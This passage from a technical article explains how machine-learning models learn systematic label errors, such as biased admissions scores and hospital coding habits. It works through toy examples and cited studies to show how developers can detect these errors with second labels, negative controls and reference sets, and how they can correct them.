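The change in probability was 0.912, so the model reproduced about 91% of the bias in its labels. With unbiased labels, the female version scored 0.67 points higher. At b = 2.5, the formula therefore gives the male version an advantage of −0.67 + 5 × 0.912, or about 3.9 points. The measured differences matched the formula closely. If the programme had admitted the top 20% by predicted score, it would have admitted almost no women.

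The 0.67-point difference in women's favour almost disappeared when the researchers gave the model a broader set of inputs, including more detail about academic performance. The difference did not come from label bias. A likely explanation is that the embeddings missed some relevant qualities that were more common among women, and the model used signs of gender in their place. Leaving out relevant information can therefore also make a model rely on the wrong features.

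For the alternative, Isley and colleagues worked with admissions staff to define 396 measures: 335 of academic record, 39 of recommendation letters, 14 of essays and 8 of work history. Language models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series then scored every application on each measure. The researchers call the list of scores a rubric embedding. They trained a model on these scores and compared it with several others, including a kitchen-sink model that used both the rubric and the ordinary embeddings.

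The rubric model predicted the biased labels less well than the kitchen-sink model and the one with ordinary embeddings, but it was the most accurate on the original scores. Its predictions barely differed between male and female versions of an application. At every level of bias, it also selected the group with the highest average original score and the most even balance of men and women. Removing clues to gender before computing the embeddings worked less well, as did averaging the predictions for the male and female versions. The averaging also cancelled the 0.67 points, which penalised women for a difference that was not in the original scores.

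The theorem explains why the rubric model performed better. If admissions officers base their scores on the qualities in the rubric, the ordinary embeddings add no information about the original score among applicants with the same rubric scores. But the embeddings still reveal gender, which predicts the bias in the label. Adding them therefore makes the model better at predicting the label but worse at predicting the original score, as adding X2 did in the hospital example.

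However, the test suited the method well. The artificial bias depended only on gender, which the rubric left out, and the original scores came from officers whose criteria the rubric was designed to capture. Real bias may also affect legitimate criteria. Isley and colleagues give the example of public service. If women do more of it and the labels are biased against women, the model will learn to give public service too little weight. Building the rubric also took a lot of time and expert knowledge.

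Shared measurement error is a harder case because the affected predictor may be one that any expert would include. A doctor writing a rubric for kidney disease would leave out the count of minor complaints but include the patient's past diagnoses, which also reflect the hospital's coding habits.

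## How can such a feature be detected?

In the linear hospital example, the label is Y = T + 0.5M + e, the blood test X1 reflects the illness T, and the count of minor complaints X2 reflects the hospital's thoroughness M. But the records alone do not show that M is thoroughness. It could instead be the patient's frailty, which causes minor complaints and makes the illness more severe. In that case, the severity the developer wants to know is T + 0.5M, the only error in the label is the random error e, and X2 is a useful sign of frailty.

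The recorded values of X1, X2 and Y have the same averages, variances and covariances in both cases. If the variables are normally distributed, these figures describe the data completely, so no algorithm could tell the two cases apart using only X1, X2 and Y. Yet adding X2 makes the model worse in one case and better in the other.

| Mean squared error | M is thoroughness | M is frailty |
|---|---|---|
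| On the recorded label, X1 only | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| On the recorded label, X1 and X2 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| On the true value, X1 only | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| On the true value, X1 and X2 | 0.625 | 0.625 |

Every test for a spurious proxy feature needs outside information, such as another measurement of the illness or knowledge of how the hospital produced its records. A test can mislead if that information is wrong.

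### Scoring the model against a second label

The strongest test uses a second label whose errors have a different source. Suppose nurses who never see the hospital's codes also score each patient's illness. Their score is Y2 = T + e2, where e2 is independent of everything else and has a variance of 0.5. The developer still trains the models on Y but evaluates them on Y2.

With X1 alone, the error on the nurses' scores is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. Adding X2 raises it to 0.625 + 0.5 = 1.125, although it lowers the error on the original label from 1.0 to 0.875. The final 0.5 in each sum comes from the nurses' own mistakes, which are unrelated to the predictions. The increase of 0.125 is therefore exactly how much X2 increases the error in predicting the true value.

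The second label doesn't have to be very accurate. The nurses' random error, e2, has twice the variance of the hospital's, e, and the test still gives the right answer. A noisier label only requires more patients. In this example, about 270 patients would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If the variance of e2 were 2, the developer would need about 640.

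Independence matters much more. Suppose the nurses read the codes, so that their score contains dM. Adding X2 then changes the error on their score by 0.125 − 0.5d, so X2 appears to help if d is above 0.25. The developer would therefore keep the harmful feature if the second label had just over half of the first label's shared error.

The test can also lead a developer to drop a useful predictor if the second label measures too little. If M is frailty, but the nurses score only the part of the illness that shows in blood results, Y2 is again T + e2, and the developer would wrongly drop X2.

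Mhasawade and colleagues worked out what a second label can establish about fairness, specifically about whether people with the same risk score have the same average outcome in every group. Suppose the second label depends on the true value, and group membership and the predictors affect it only through that value. If the second label differs between groups at equal scores, the true value must differ too. The true value can also differ when the second label doesn't, because a crude label can hide the difference. The count of chronic conditions used to expose the health-cost model is a second label, but it meets these conditions only if doctors diagnose equally ill patients equally often.

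Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), had crowd workers check suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets. In ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the workers agreed on a different label for 1,428 photographs. Northcutt and colleagues scored 34 existing image recognition models on these photographs, first with the original labels and then with the corrected ones. With the corrected labels, NASNet, a large network, fell from first place to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The large models had reproduced more of the labelling errors on photographs outside their training data, which the paper says is not "overfitting in the classical sense". The ranking on the full test set hardly changed, because the corrected photographs made up only 2.9% of the images compared.

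Part of this reversal was unavoidable, because a model that matches the original label for one of these photographs can't match the corrected one. The corrected labels may also have favoured ResNet-50 and similar models. Workers saw the original label and one alternative, which came from a ResNet-50 network, and a correction counted only if they agreed on that alternative. ResNet-50 rose from 20th place to second, and ResNet-18 has a similar design. The result shows that models learn systematic label errors, but it is weaker evidence that small models learn fewer of them.

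### Using a small set of reference labels

Reference labels are expensive, so a developer may afford only a few hundred. If these cases also have the original label, the developer can subtract one label from the other and train a model to predict the difference. In the example with the nurses, the difference is 0.5M + e − e2, and its best prediction is 0.25·X2. This can reveal a harmful feature that nobody suspected, even one that the model builds from many columns, though finding one of those takes more cases.

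However, a feature can predict the difference between the labels and still be useful. If the hospital understates severe illness, the difference depends on how ill the patient is, so a good blood test will also help to predict it. Before dropping a feature, the developer should check that removing it lowers the error on the reference labels.

In *A Machine Learning-based Framework towards Assessment of Labelers' Biases*, Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky propose a way to rank labellers by bias when the reference labels cover different cases from the original labels. They define bias as the gap between two groups in the share of truly positive cases that a labeller marks as positive. For example, a recruiter might recognise 95% of the qualified men but only 80% of the qualified women.

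The method first trains a separate model to imitate each labeller. It then adjusts the models' decision thresholds so that the ratio of positive predictions to positive labels is the same for every labeller and both groups. This step is meant to remove bias that comes from the training rather than from the labeller. Finally, all the models classify the reference cases, and the method ranks the labellers by the gaps in their models' results. The method works because a model trained on a person's decisions tends to reproduce that person's bias.

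Dong and colleagues tested the method on four public datasets with simulated labellers, using 400 reference cases from each group. It ranked the labellers as well as or better than the usual method, which compares how often a labeller gives each group a positive label. They point out that methods for learning from noisy labels usually assume that labellers do not share a false belief, but theirs does not need most labellers to be right.

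But simulated labellers are simpler than real ones, and the theoretical guarantee holds only if each model has the correct form for how its labeller decides. The developer must also specify the groups in advance. The method only ranks labellers, so even the best-ranked one could be badly biased.

### Why tools that look for disagreement miss learned errors

It takes less work to look for wrong labels only among the cases where a model disagrees with the record. Northcutt and colleagues used a method of this kind, called confident learning, to choose which labels their workers would check. A model first estimates the probability of each class for cases it was not trained on. The method uses these probabilities to estimate how often labellers mistake each class for each other class, and so how many labels are wrong. It then flags that many cases, choosing those where the recorded label looks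 least likely compared with the best alternative.

Confident learning assumes that the chance of a labelling error depends only on the true class. Labellers may mistake tigers for cheetahs more often than for CD players, but each mistake is assumed to be equally likely for every photograph of a tiger. Shared measurement error breaks this assumption, because something in the input predicts which cases have the wrong label.

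In the earlier example, where 10% of labels are wrong and all the errors fall among 15% of the cases, the model learns the wrong answer for that whole group. With 1,000 cases, its predictions match the group's 100 wrong labels and differ from the 50 correct ones. A developer who changed labels to match the predictions would make all 150 wrong.

Disagreement still helps when errors are less concentrated. Experts later reviewed 1,934 ImageNet photographs, about half of them flagged by the tool. They found a wrong or incomplete label on 41% of the flagged photographs and 16% of the others. But 89% of the test set was unflagged, so about three quarters of all the errors were in unflagged photographs. Models may not have learned all of these errors. In more than half of the unflagged photographs with a faulty label, the recorded label was correct but so was another, for example because the picture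 showed two objects.

Tests with artificial errors can make tools for finding wrong labels look better than they are. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) estimated how strongly each training case affects a model's predictions, since wrongly labelled cases tend to have an unusual effect. They flipped 20% of the labels of one class in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the method found nearly 90% of the wrong labels. On chest X-rays, images with flipped labels also had higher influence scores. In both tests, most images of the affected class kept their correct label, and nothing in an image indicated whether its label had been flipped. The model could therefore learn the right answer, which made the wrong labels stand out.

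*From Ground Truth to Measurement* observes that existing approaches often treat labelling errors as random or adversarial rather than as a result of how people judge. Comparing several labellers can't reveal a mistake they all make, although researchers such as Egami and Shin can use three or more imperfect labels to correct estimates.

### Predicting the label from metadata alone

A developer who knows how the records were produced can train a model only on metadata, such as the hospital, the scanner or the annotator's name. If this model predicts the label well, the full model could be using the same information, even if its inputs don't include the metadata columns.

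*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) applied this test to 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients. A neural network given only the image detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. A model given only details such as the scanner and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority reached 0.89. Adding the image to these details did not improve the result.

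From the image alone, the networks could also identify the scanner model almost perfectly and predict priority orders with an AUC of 0.79. To find out whether the fracture network relied on such information, Badgeley and colleagues tested it on smaller sets of X-rays in which patients with and without fractures were increasingly alike.

| Patients with and without fractures matched on | AUC of the image-only network |
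|---|---|
| Nothing (random selection) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Age, sex, weight relative to height, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| All of these and the hospital details | 0.52 |

With full matching, the network did no better than chance. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on another group's fracture model, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. They had fewer variables to match on for this model, so it may have relied on something they could not check. Still, the result suggests that matching does not necessarily make fractures undetectable.

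These results are strong evidence that the image-only network relied on information other than the fracture itself, but they don't show that any label was wrong. A doctor may mark an order as a priority because the patient probably has a fracture, and the radiologist may then find one. The details would predict label errors only if they also affected the diagnosis, for example if radiologists looked harder at priority scans and missed more fractures in the rest.

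All metadata-only tests have this limitation. In the linear example, the hospital explains 17% of the variance in recorded severity (0.25/1.5). The figure would be the same if the hospitals coded identically but some had sicker patients. A poor result from the metadata model doesn't rule out shared error either, because the metadata may not include the source of the error. For instance, annotators' names can't be used to detect a mistake that every annotator makes.

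A related test hides the relevant part of the input, as Gururangan and colleagues did when they removed the premise from natural language inference examples. *Mask of Truth* (2025) covered different regions of medical images and measured how well neural networks still performed. On chest X-rays, the test gave strong evidence that the networks relied on irrelevant regions. It found no such evidence for glaucoma detection in photographs of the eye, but the paper warns that a network can rely on the right region but the wrong feature within it. Reliance on thorough hospital coding would be even harder to detect this way, because the coding affects the same columns as the illness.

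### Holding out whole sites, instruments or annotators

Developers often hold out whole hospitals instead of splitting patients at random, to see whether the model has learned something local.

If the developer of the linear model tests it at a new hospital with thoroughness m, using that hospital's recorded labels, the test may not reveal an error that the new hospital also makes.

| Thoroughness of the new hospital | Error on its labels, X1 only | Error on its labels, X1 and X2 |
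|---|---|---|
| m = 0 (average) | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| m = 1 or m = −1 | 1.0 | 0.875 |

X2 raises the error when m is between about −0.58 and 0.58, and lowers it otherwise. If thoroughness is normally distributed, a test on a single new hospital will make X2 look harmful 44% of the time and useful 56%. Averaged over many new hospitals, X2 lowers the error from 1.0 to 0.875, the same as with a random split.

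The developer can also check how well the model ranks patients within each hospital. Because M is the same for all patients in a hospital, adding X2 lowers the correlation between predictions and labels there from 0.63 to 0.60, however thorough the hospital is. If M were frailty and varied between patients of the same hospital, X2 would still improve the ranking. A developer who knows which hospital produced each record can therefore distinguish the two explanations.

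But this check would miss an error that varies within hospitals, such as one caused by a doctor's habits or a patient's tendency to seek care. It would also make a feature look useless if the feature reflected real differences in illness between hospitals.

Average performance at a new hospital can hide other problems too. In the MIT study *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to detect whether an image showed any abnormality. They tested the models on new images from these collections and on 71,433 images from another hospital system. Models that did better on the original collections also tended to do better on the other system's images (correlation 0.86).

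They then searched for a subset of the new images where this relationship reversed. Their algorithm started from a table of which images each model classified correctly, and chose a fixed number of images to make the correlation as low as possible. It found 55,000 images, 77% of the total, on which the correlation was −0.60, meaning that models that did better on the familiar collections tended to do worse on these images.

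An algorithm that searches for a reversal might find one by chance. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues used some of the models to choose the images and others to measure the correlation. The correlation stayed strongly positive in random subsets and was weak in the most frequently misclassified images, so difficult images alone don't explain the result. They also report that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs.

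In MIT's article on the study, *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis writes that some of the best models at the first hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at the second. This claim is stronger than a correlation of −0.60 implies, because the correlation describes a tendency across many models and doesn't establish that the top ones came last.

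The study also scored its models against the second hospital's recorded labels. If that hospital makes systematic errors of its own, a better model could score worse on some images because its correct predictions would be counted as wrong. A model that has learned errors common to both hospitals will score well at both. A developer can use the method to choose which images to examine, but needs reference labels for those images to find out what went wrong.

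Testing a model at outside hospitals may not be enough to expose shortcuts. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020) found that models built like those in recent studies owed most of their performance to shortcuts, and it warns that these shortcuts may also work at outside hospitals.

Testing a model on data from held-out annotators or instruments can reveal an error only if they don't share it. Geva and colleagues held out some question writers and found that a model relied on who wrote the questions. But if slang misleads every annotator, holding some of them out will not reveal the mistake. Testing on a new brand of pulse oximeter would likewise not reveal an error common to all brands.

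### Variables that should be unrelated

Epidemiologists use *negative controls*, variables known to have no causal relation to the exposure or outcome they study. As *Negative controls* (2023) explains, an unexpected association with such a variable can be a sign of bias. A developer can similarly check whether a model's predictions correlate with a recorded condition unrelated to the illness.

Suppose the hospital in the linear example also records the severity of an unrelated condition as R + 0.5M + e3, where R has a variance of 1 and e3 a variance of 0.25. Predictions from X1 alone are uncorrelated with this record. Adding X2 raises the correlation to about 0.13, because the predictions and the record then both contain M. The developer would need about 470 patients, but no reference labels, for an 80% chance of detecting this correlation.

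A negative control outcome must be well chosen. Núñez and Matthews (2025), in *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*, discuss studies where knowing a patient's treatment affects how carefully doctors look for the outcome. They say a suitable control must share the unmeasured causes that determine whether the real outcome is found. *Negative controls for bias detection within exposure-anchored self-controlled designs* (2026) gives the example of hospital admissions for acute pancreatitis after COVID-19 vaccination. Fractures could show whether crowded hospitals delayed the diagnoses, since both conditions cause severe symptoms.

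A fracture would be a poor control for chronic kidney disease, because most people with a fracture go to hospital, whereas kidney disease can go unnoticed for years. Multiple sclerosis would be a poor control for thorough coding, because Dragan and colleagues found that diagnoses of it did not rise with a hospital's share of privately insured patients. In either case, the developer might find no correlation and wrongly conclude that the model was free of the error.

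Researchers can also easily mistake a real association for a spurious one, because ill people often have several conditions. If the supposedly unrelated condition is more common in people with kidney disease, an accurate model will predict it too. *Negative controls and how to use them* (2026) advises researchers to specify the source and expected direction of the bias in advance. This is especially useful with thousands of columns, where some surprising association will almost always appear.

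Random error in the control can hide a real problem. If the variance of e3 in the example rose from 0.25 to 5, the correlation would fall from 0.13 to 0.06. *Negative control exposure studies in the presence of measurement error* recommends combining the result with evidence subject to different biases, and warns against simply adjusting an estimate for the control.

### Psychology's tests for common method variance

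Psychologists developed similar tests for questionnaires. The simplest is Harman's single-factor test, in which a researcher checks whether one factor accounts for most of the variance in all the measures, often defined as more than half. If none does, the researcher concludes that common method variance is not a serious problem.

The test can miss shared error, and it can also indicate shared error where there is none. In the invented school example, a teacher's ratings of two traits correlated at 0.40, and 0.30 of that 0.40 came from the teacher's general impression of the pupil. If the teacher rated ten such traits, the largest factor would account for (1 + 9 × 0.40)/10, or 46% of the variance, so the ratings would pass. Ten measures with no shared error would fail if their constructs were related closely enough for the measures to correlate at 0.60, because the largest factor would then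 account for 64%.

A marker variable is psychology's version of a negative control. The researcher uses the same method to measure something that should be unrelated to the other constructs, and treats any correlation between them as a sign of shared error. For example, the teacher could also rate each pupil's physical strength. If the general impression affected this rating as much as the others, and strength was unrelated to the other traits, its correlations with the other ratings would be about 0.30. But a teacher may judge strength more objectively than diligence, and the marker would then understate the shared error.

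In *A Tale of Three Perspectives*, Richardson, Simmering and Sturman (2009) used simulated data to compare three tests. The first used the marker's simple correlations with the other measures. The second put the marker into a confirmatory factor analysis, a statistical model in which the researcher specifies which factors affect which measures. The third replaced the marker with an unmeasured "method" factor that could affect every measure. The factor analysis with a marker proved to be of some value, but the other two tests and Harman's test did not.

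Harman's test and the unmeasured factor fail because both try to identify shared error from the correlations among the measures alone. A factor common to all the measures could be a teacher's general impression or a real quality of the pupils, just as M could be thoroughness or frailty. A marker adds outside information, but it helps only if the researcher is right that the marker is unrelated to the constructs and subject to the same error.

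## How can labels be collected so that they do not share the error?

The surest way to keep a model from learning a spurious proxy feature is to train it on a label that does not contain the error. Developers usually use whichever label is already in their records, but they often have alternatives. For example, researchers replaced health costs with a count of chronic conditions.

Another example is osteoarthritis of the knee, which radiologists grade from X-rays on a five-point scale, the Kellgren–Lawrence grade. In the United States, Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. Something outside the knee, such as stress, may add to their pain. Or the grade, which doctors developed decades ago in White British patients, may miss some of the damage. A model trained on the grades could not show which explanation is right, because it would learn to miss any damage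 that the grade misses. Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021) describes how researchers trained a neural network to predict patients' reports of pain rather than the grades.

The data covered 4,172 people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. They answered questions about pain in each knee during various activities, and their answers were converted to a score from 0 to 100. The network's only input was the X-ray. As a secondary task, it predicted the radiologists' grade and 18 other features they look for, so the old label still had some influence. The researchers trained the network on 2,877 patients and tested it on the other 1,295.

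| | Gap in pain between Black and other patients (points) | Share of the gap explained |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 10.6 | – |
| Adjusted for the radiologists' grade | 9.7 | 9% |
| Adjusted for the network's prediction | 6.1 | 43% |

The 95% interval is 3% to 16% for the grade and 33% to 56% for the network. The network's predictions explained 16% of the variance in pain, compared with 10% for the grade. The researchers reported that the same kind of network explained 87% of the variance in the grade when trained to predict it. A developer who chose the label easiest to predict would therefore have kept the grade as the label.

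### What errors does the new label bring?

Two people with the same pain may give different answers, and low mood can make pain worse. Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023) trained networks on more than 50,000 X-rays paired with scores from the same questionnaire, and they note that factors inside and outside the knee affect how a patient perceives pain. The effect of mood is part of the true value if the label is meant to measure pain, but it is an error if the label is meant to measure damage to the knee.

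An X-ray may show signs of a patient's weight, age or race, but it doesn't show mood. If one group reports more pain for reasons outside the knee, the network could learn to predict higher pain from signs that a patient belongs to that group. Adjusting for its predictions would then shrink the racial gap in pain without revealing any knee damage. After the researchers adjusted for race, income and education, the predictions were still strongly related to pain (the coefficient fell from 0.94 to 0.83). The network had therefore learned more than group membership, but this doesn't show how much of the 43% came from group membership.

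The researchers got better evidence from another experiment, in which they trained a network without any Black patients so that it could not learn to link signs of race with Black patients' scores. It still explained roughly a fifth of the gap, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse groups explained 4.9 times as much as the grade. The researchers credit the diversity of the data, which may have helped these networks learn kinds of damage that are rare in non-Black patients. But the same difference would appear if the networks had partly learned to recognise race.

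Jure Leskovec, one of the researchers, told Stanford HAI that "the pain is in the knee." That claim is stronger than the results support, because 57% of the gap remained after adjusting for the network's predictions.

Some errors cancel out if the label compares two measurements from the same person. Chang, Felson and colleagues trained a network on MRI scans of people with frequent pain in only one knee, comparing the painful knee with the other. If someone's answering habits add H to every pain score, the scores for the two knees are T1 + H and T2 + H, where T1 and T2 are the scores without that error, and their difference is T1 − T2. But a model trained this way learns nothing from people whose knees hurt equally, and it can't be used to explain why one person has more pain than another.

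### Questions to ask about a proxy label

Guerdan and colleagues recommend judging a label by several kinds of evidence. The table presents their framework as questions, applied to the pain scores.

| Question | Answer for the pain scores |
|---|---|
| What would still be wrong if a model predicted the label perfectly? | It would also predict the effects of stress and answering habits. |
| Would another rater, or the same one on another day, give the same label? | Only the patient can report the pain, and it may change from week to week. |
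| Did past decisions change the outcome? | Painkillers or surgery may have relieved some patients' pain. |
| Did the people who made those decisions know something that the data omit? | A surgeon may have seen how badly a patient walked. |
| Whose outcome is missing, and why? | The researchers left out 13% of participants because of missing data or poor X-rays. |
| Does the model also predict other plausible labels? | Its predictions were weakly related to later worsening of the radiologists' grade. |
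| How wrong could the label be before the conclusion changed? | This depends on how much answering habits differ between groups. |

Past decisions matter most for labels such as re-arrest and little when annotators label a fixed text, because a past decision cannot change what the text says.

Testing a model against other labels can mislead if those labels share a source. Guerdan and colleagues mention that child-welfare agencies may track confirmed allegations of abuse, placements in foster care and hospital admissions. The agency's judgement affects which allegations it confirms and which children it places in foster care, so a model that predicts both may have learned the agency's habits. Predicting hospital admissions well would be stronger evidence, because doctors decide those.

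Developers should add one more question to the list for every predictor: who or what produced it, and did they also produce the label?

### Keeping the sources apart

In the linear hospital example, the model gives no weight to the number of minor complaints, X2, if the hospital's thoroughness, M, does not affect either X2 or the label, or affects only one of them. Removing M from the label is better than removing it from X2. If M remains in the label alone, the model can't learn the error from X2, but the label is still wrong, and so is any test that relies on it.

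A developer can take the label from a different record than the predictors, such as a national death register instead of the hospital's files. Different people can supply the label and the predictors, as when pupils describe themselves and teachers rate them. If a pulse oximeter provides a predictor, the label can use oxygen measured in a blood sample. But one cause may still produce errors in both sources. For example, a cancer registry and a hospital may both lack a record of someone who avoids doctors.

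Taking the measurements at different times helps only with errors that don't persist. Suppose the hospital's thoroughness in recording the label has a correlation of r with its thoroughness in recording the history. The weight on X2 is then 0.25r, and X2 adds 0.125r² to the error on the true value. If the hospital's habits last (r = 0.9), X2 adds 0.10, only about a fifth less than when r = 1. If the error came from a clerk being careless on one day, r is near zero and X2 adds almost no error.

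People who assign labels can also copy the error in a predictor they see. Suppose a panel of doctors sees the blood test X1 = T + u1 when judging how ill each patient was. Their judgements are perfect except that they include a fifth of the test's random error, so the label is T + 0.2·u1. A model that uses X1 then gives it a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.5. Its error on the label falls from 0.50 to 0.32, while its error on the true value rises slightly, from 0.50 to 0.52, so the main damage is that the model looks much more accurate than it is.

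*Blinding* hides the predictors from the person who assigns the label, so that errors in the predictors do not affect the label. However, doctors who can't see a useful test may make worse diagnoses. If they need the test, the developer can let them use it and remove it from the model's predictors instead. Blinding also does not help if the doctors rely on notes that contain the hospital's usual omissions.

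### How often do medical studies blind their assessors?

The CHARMS checklist, in *Critical Appraisal and Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews of Prediction Modelling Studies*, has reviewers check whether assessors knew the predictors when they determined the outcome. Reviewers also check whether any predictor formed part of the outcome, as can happen when a panel makes the diagnosis.

In *Risk of bias of prognostic models developed using machine learning*, Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2022) asked similar questions about 152 cancer models from 62 publications.

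| Question | Yes or probably yes | No or probably no | No information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did assessors determine the outcome without knowing the predictors? | 70% | 4% | 26% |
| Did they assess the predictors without knowing the outcome? | 48% | 1% | 51% |
| Did the definition of the outcome exclude the predictors? | 77% | 4% | 19% |
| Was the time between the two assessments appropriate? | 66% | 3% | 31% |

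These figures may overstate how good practice is in other fields, because about a third of the publications used objective outcomes such as death, which an assessor's knowledge can hardly influence.

Explicit reports of blinding are much rarer. *Artificial intelligence in the risk prediction models of cardiovascular disease* (Cai, Cai and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 79 articles. Only 11 reported that assessors were blind to other information when they measured the outcome, and two reported that they were not. The cancer review's figure is probably higher partly because Dhiman and colleagues also counted "probably yes". *Diabetic Foot Ulcer Classification Models Using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Techniques* found that eight studies using existing records did not mention whether assessors knew the outcome when they assessed the predictors.

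Even full reporting would not rule out shared measurement error. Dhiman and colleagues used a standard tool, PROBAST, but none of its 20 questions covers whether the same source produced the predictors and the outcome. A study could pass every question about blinding even if one hospital's coders recorded both the predictors and the outcome.

### Why more raters are not enough

Developers often ask several people to label each case and average their answers. Suppose each rater's error has a part that all raters share, with variance 0.25, and an individual part, with variance 0.75. The average of n raters then has an error variance of

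0.25 + 0.75/n

The table also shows how closely the averages of two separate panels would agree, and how closely each average would follow the true value, if the true values had a variance of 1.

| Raters per panel | Error variance of the average | Correlation between two panels | Correlation with the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.29 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
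| No limit | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Adding raters never reduces the error variance below 0.25, but it raises agreement between the panels towards 1. A developer who relied on that agreement would conclude that the labels were nearly perfect.

If the shared part is 0.5M, as in the hospital example, the weight on X2 stays at 0.25 for any number of raters. Extra raters mainly reduce individual errors, which do the least harm because training on many cases already averages most of them out.

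Recruiting raters who make different errors helps more than adding raters who share the same one. Suppose raters come from two groups, each with its own shared error of variance 0.25, and the two shared errors are uncorrelated. If each rater's individual error has variance 0.75, averaging five raters from each group gives an error variance of 0.25/2 + 0.75/10 = 0.20. Averaging raters from only one group could never bring it below 0.25.

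To find raters or instruments whose errors differ, a developer can start by listing what might mislead each candidate. Mood affects a patient's report of knee pain, a radiologist's grade misses what the grading scale leaves out, and general fitness affects a timed walk. If reference labels exist for a few cases, the developer can then use them to estimate how strongly the candidates' errors correlate. Raters from different employers may still share errors, since even language models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

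Adding a less accurate rater can improve the average label more than adding a more accurate one whose errors correlate with the first rater's. If the first rater's errors have a variance of 1, adding a second rater with the same error variance and an error correlation of 0.8 reduces the error variance of the average only to 0.90. Adding a rater with an error variance of 1.5 but unrelated errors reduces it to 0.63.

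If one label is free of the shared error, the developer should usually train on it alone, given enough cases. In the hospital example, training on the average of the hospital's severity score and the nurses' independent score leaves a weight of 0.125 on X2, whereas training on the nurses' score alone reduces that weight to zero.

### Designing a small reference set

Good labels may be too expensive to collect for every case. If a nurse's assessment cost $50, labelling 100,000 training cases would cost $5 million. But the test that exposed X2 in the previous section needed only about 270 patients, and assessing them would cost $13,500.

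The choice of cases to label matters as much as their number. In the earlier sepsis example, doctors ordered cultures for 100 of 1,000 patients, and ten of the other 900 had sepsis that nobody suspected. Collecting reference labels for only the 100 would miss those ten. The developer could instead collect them for all 100 and a random 300 of the rest, counting each of the 300 as three patients. This would find about three of the missed cases and give an estimate of about ten in total. The estimate would be rough, but it would show that doctors had missed some cases.

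If the developer suspects a feature, cases with extreme values of it are the most informative. The models with and without X2 make nearly the same prediction for a patient with an average number of complaints, so that patient's reference label hardly helps to choose between them. If the variables are normally distributed, about 80 patients from the top and bottom tenths of X2 would be enough, instead of 270. The harm measured in these patients would be larger than in the whole population, so the developer would have to reweight the cases to estimate the population average. A sample chosen this way could also miss a feature that nobody suspected, so part of the reference set should be a random sample of the people on whom the hospital will use the model.

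The people who assign the reference labels should not see the recorded label or the model's prediction. The developer should also set aside some reference cases for the final test. If the developer uses the same 270 cases to choose among hundreds of features and then to measure accuracy, some features will pass by chance, which is ordinary overfitting.

### When no better label exists

For some constructs, such as pain, nobody can supply a more accurate label than the one in use. Guerdan and colleagues list methods that estimate the errors of several imperfect labels without a reference, including latent class analysis and the Hui–Walter framework from medical testing. Latent class analysis assumes the labels are independent once we know the true value. If three annotators all mistake harmless slang for abuse, the analysis will count their agreement as evidence of abuse. A team that plans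 to use such a method should therefore collect labels from separate sources from the start.

Another option is to predict something easier to measure. A hospital may not know who has undetected kidney disease, but it can record who later dies or starts dialysis. These outcomes are rarer and take longer to appear, and access to care still affects who gets dialysis.

A sensitivity analysis can show how wrong the label would have to be to change a decision. Suppose the developer in the hospital example can't tell whether M is thoroughness or frailty, and it may be a mixture. Let s be the share of M's effect on the label that reflects real illness. Adding X2 then changes the error on the true value by

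0.125 × (1 − 2s)

X2 helps if s is above one half and does harm if s is below it. The developer does not need the exact value of s, but doctors and coders must be able to judge whether it is above or below one half. If they can't, the hospital could still use the model to forecast its coders' workload, which depends on what they will record, but it would have no good reason to use the model to decide who receives care.

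## What can be corrected after the data are collected?

A developer who can't collect better labels can try to correct the existing ones statistically. The predictors and a single label are not enough to do this, because a thorough hospital and a hospital with frail patients could produce the same records. Each correction method therefore adds an assumption, usually that some measurements do not share errors.

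### Treating several measures as signs of one value

A *latent variable model* treats several measures as imperfect signs of one unobserved value. Suppose three measures of illness, A, B and C, correlate with the true value at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and their errors are independent. A and B then correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, A and C at 0.48, and B and C at 0.42. A researcher can work out A's correlation with the true value from these three figures alone: √(0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42) = 0.8.

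But if B and C share an error that raises their correlation from 0.42 to 0.62, the same calculation gives the wrong answer for all three measures.

| Measure | Real correlation with the true value | Estimate when B and C share an error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.73 |

A is the best measure but now looks like the worst, because it lacks the error that the other two share. The model fits the three correlations perfectly with or without the shared error, so we can't detect that error from the fit.

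*Achieving Fair Inference Using Error-Prone Outcomes* (Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues, 2021) applied such a model to the health-cost data that Obermeyer and colleagues released. The model used eight measures of a patient's health: total costs, avoidable costs, the number of active chronic conditions, blood pressure, cholesterol, and laboratory signs of diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure. It assumes that these measures are independent of one another once we know the patient's true health.

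The researchers split the patients in half. They used the first half to estimate how race and the previous year's records predict health, and how health affects the eight measures. They then predicted the health of the other half, setting everyone's race to the same value so that race had no direct effect on the prediction. To test the result, they compared the number of chronic conditions in Black and White patients with equal scores.

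| Score | White patients' chronic conditions relative to Black patients' | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Based on cost | −0.96 | −1.06 to −0.86 |
| Based on cost, with race set to the same value | −0.58 | −0.68 to −0.48 |
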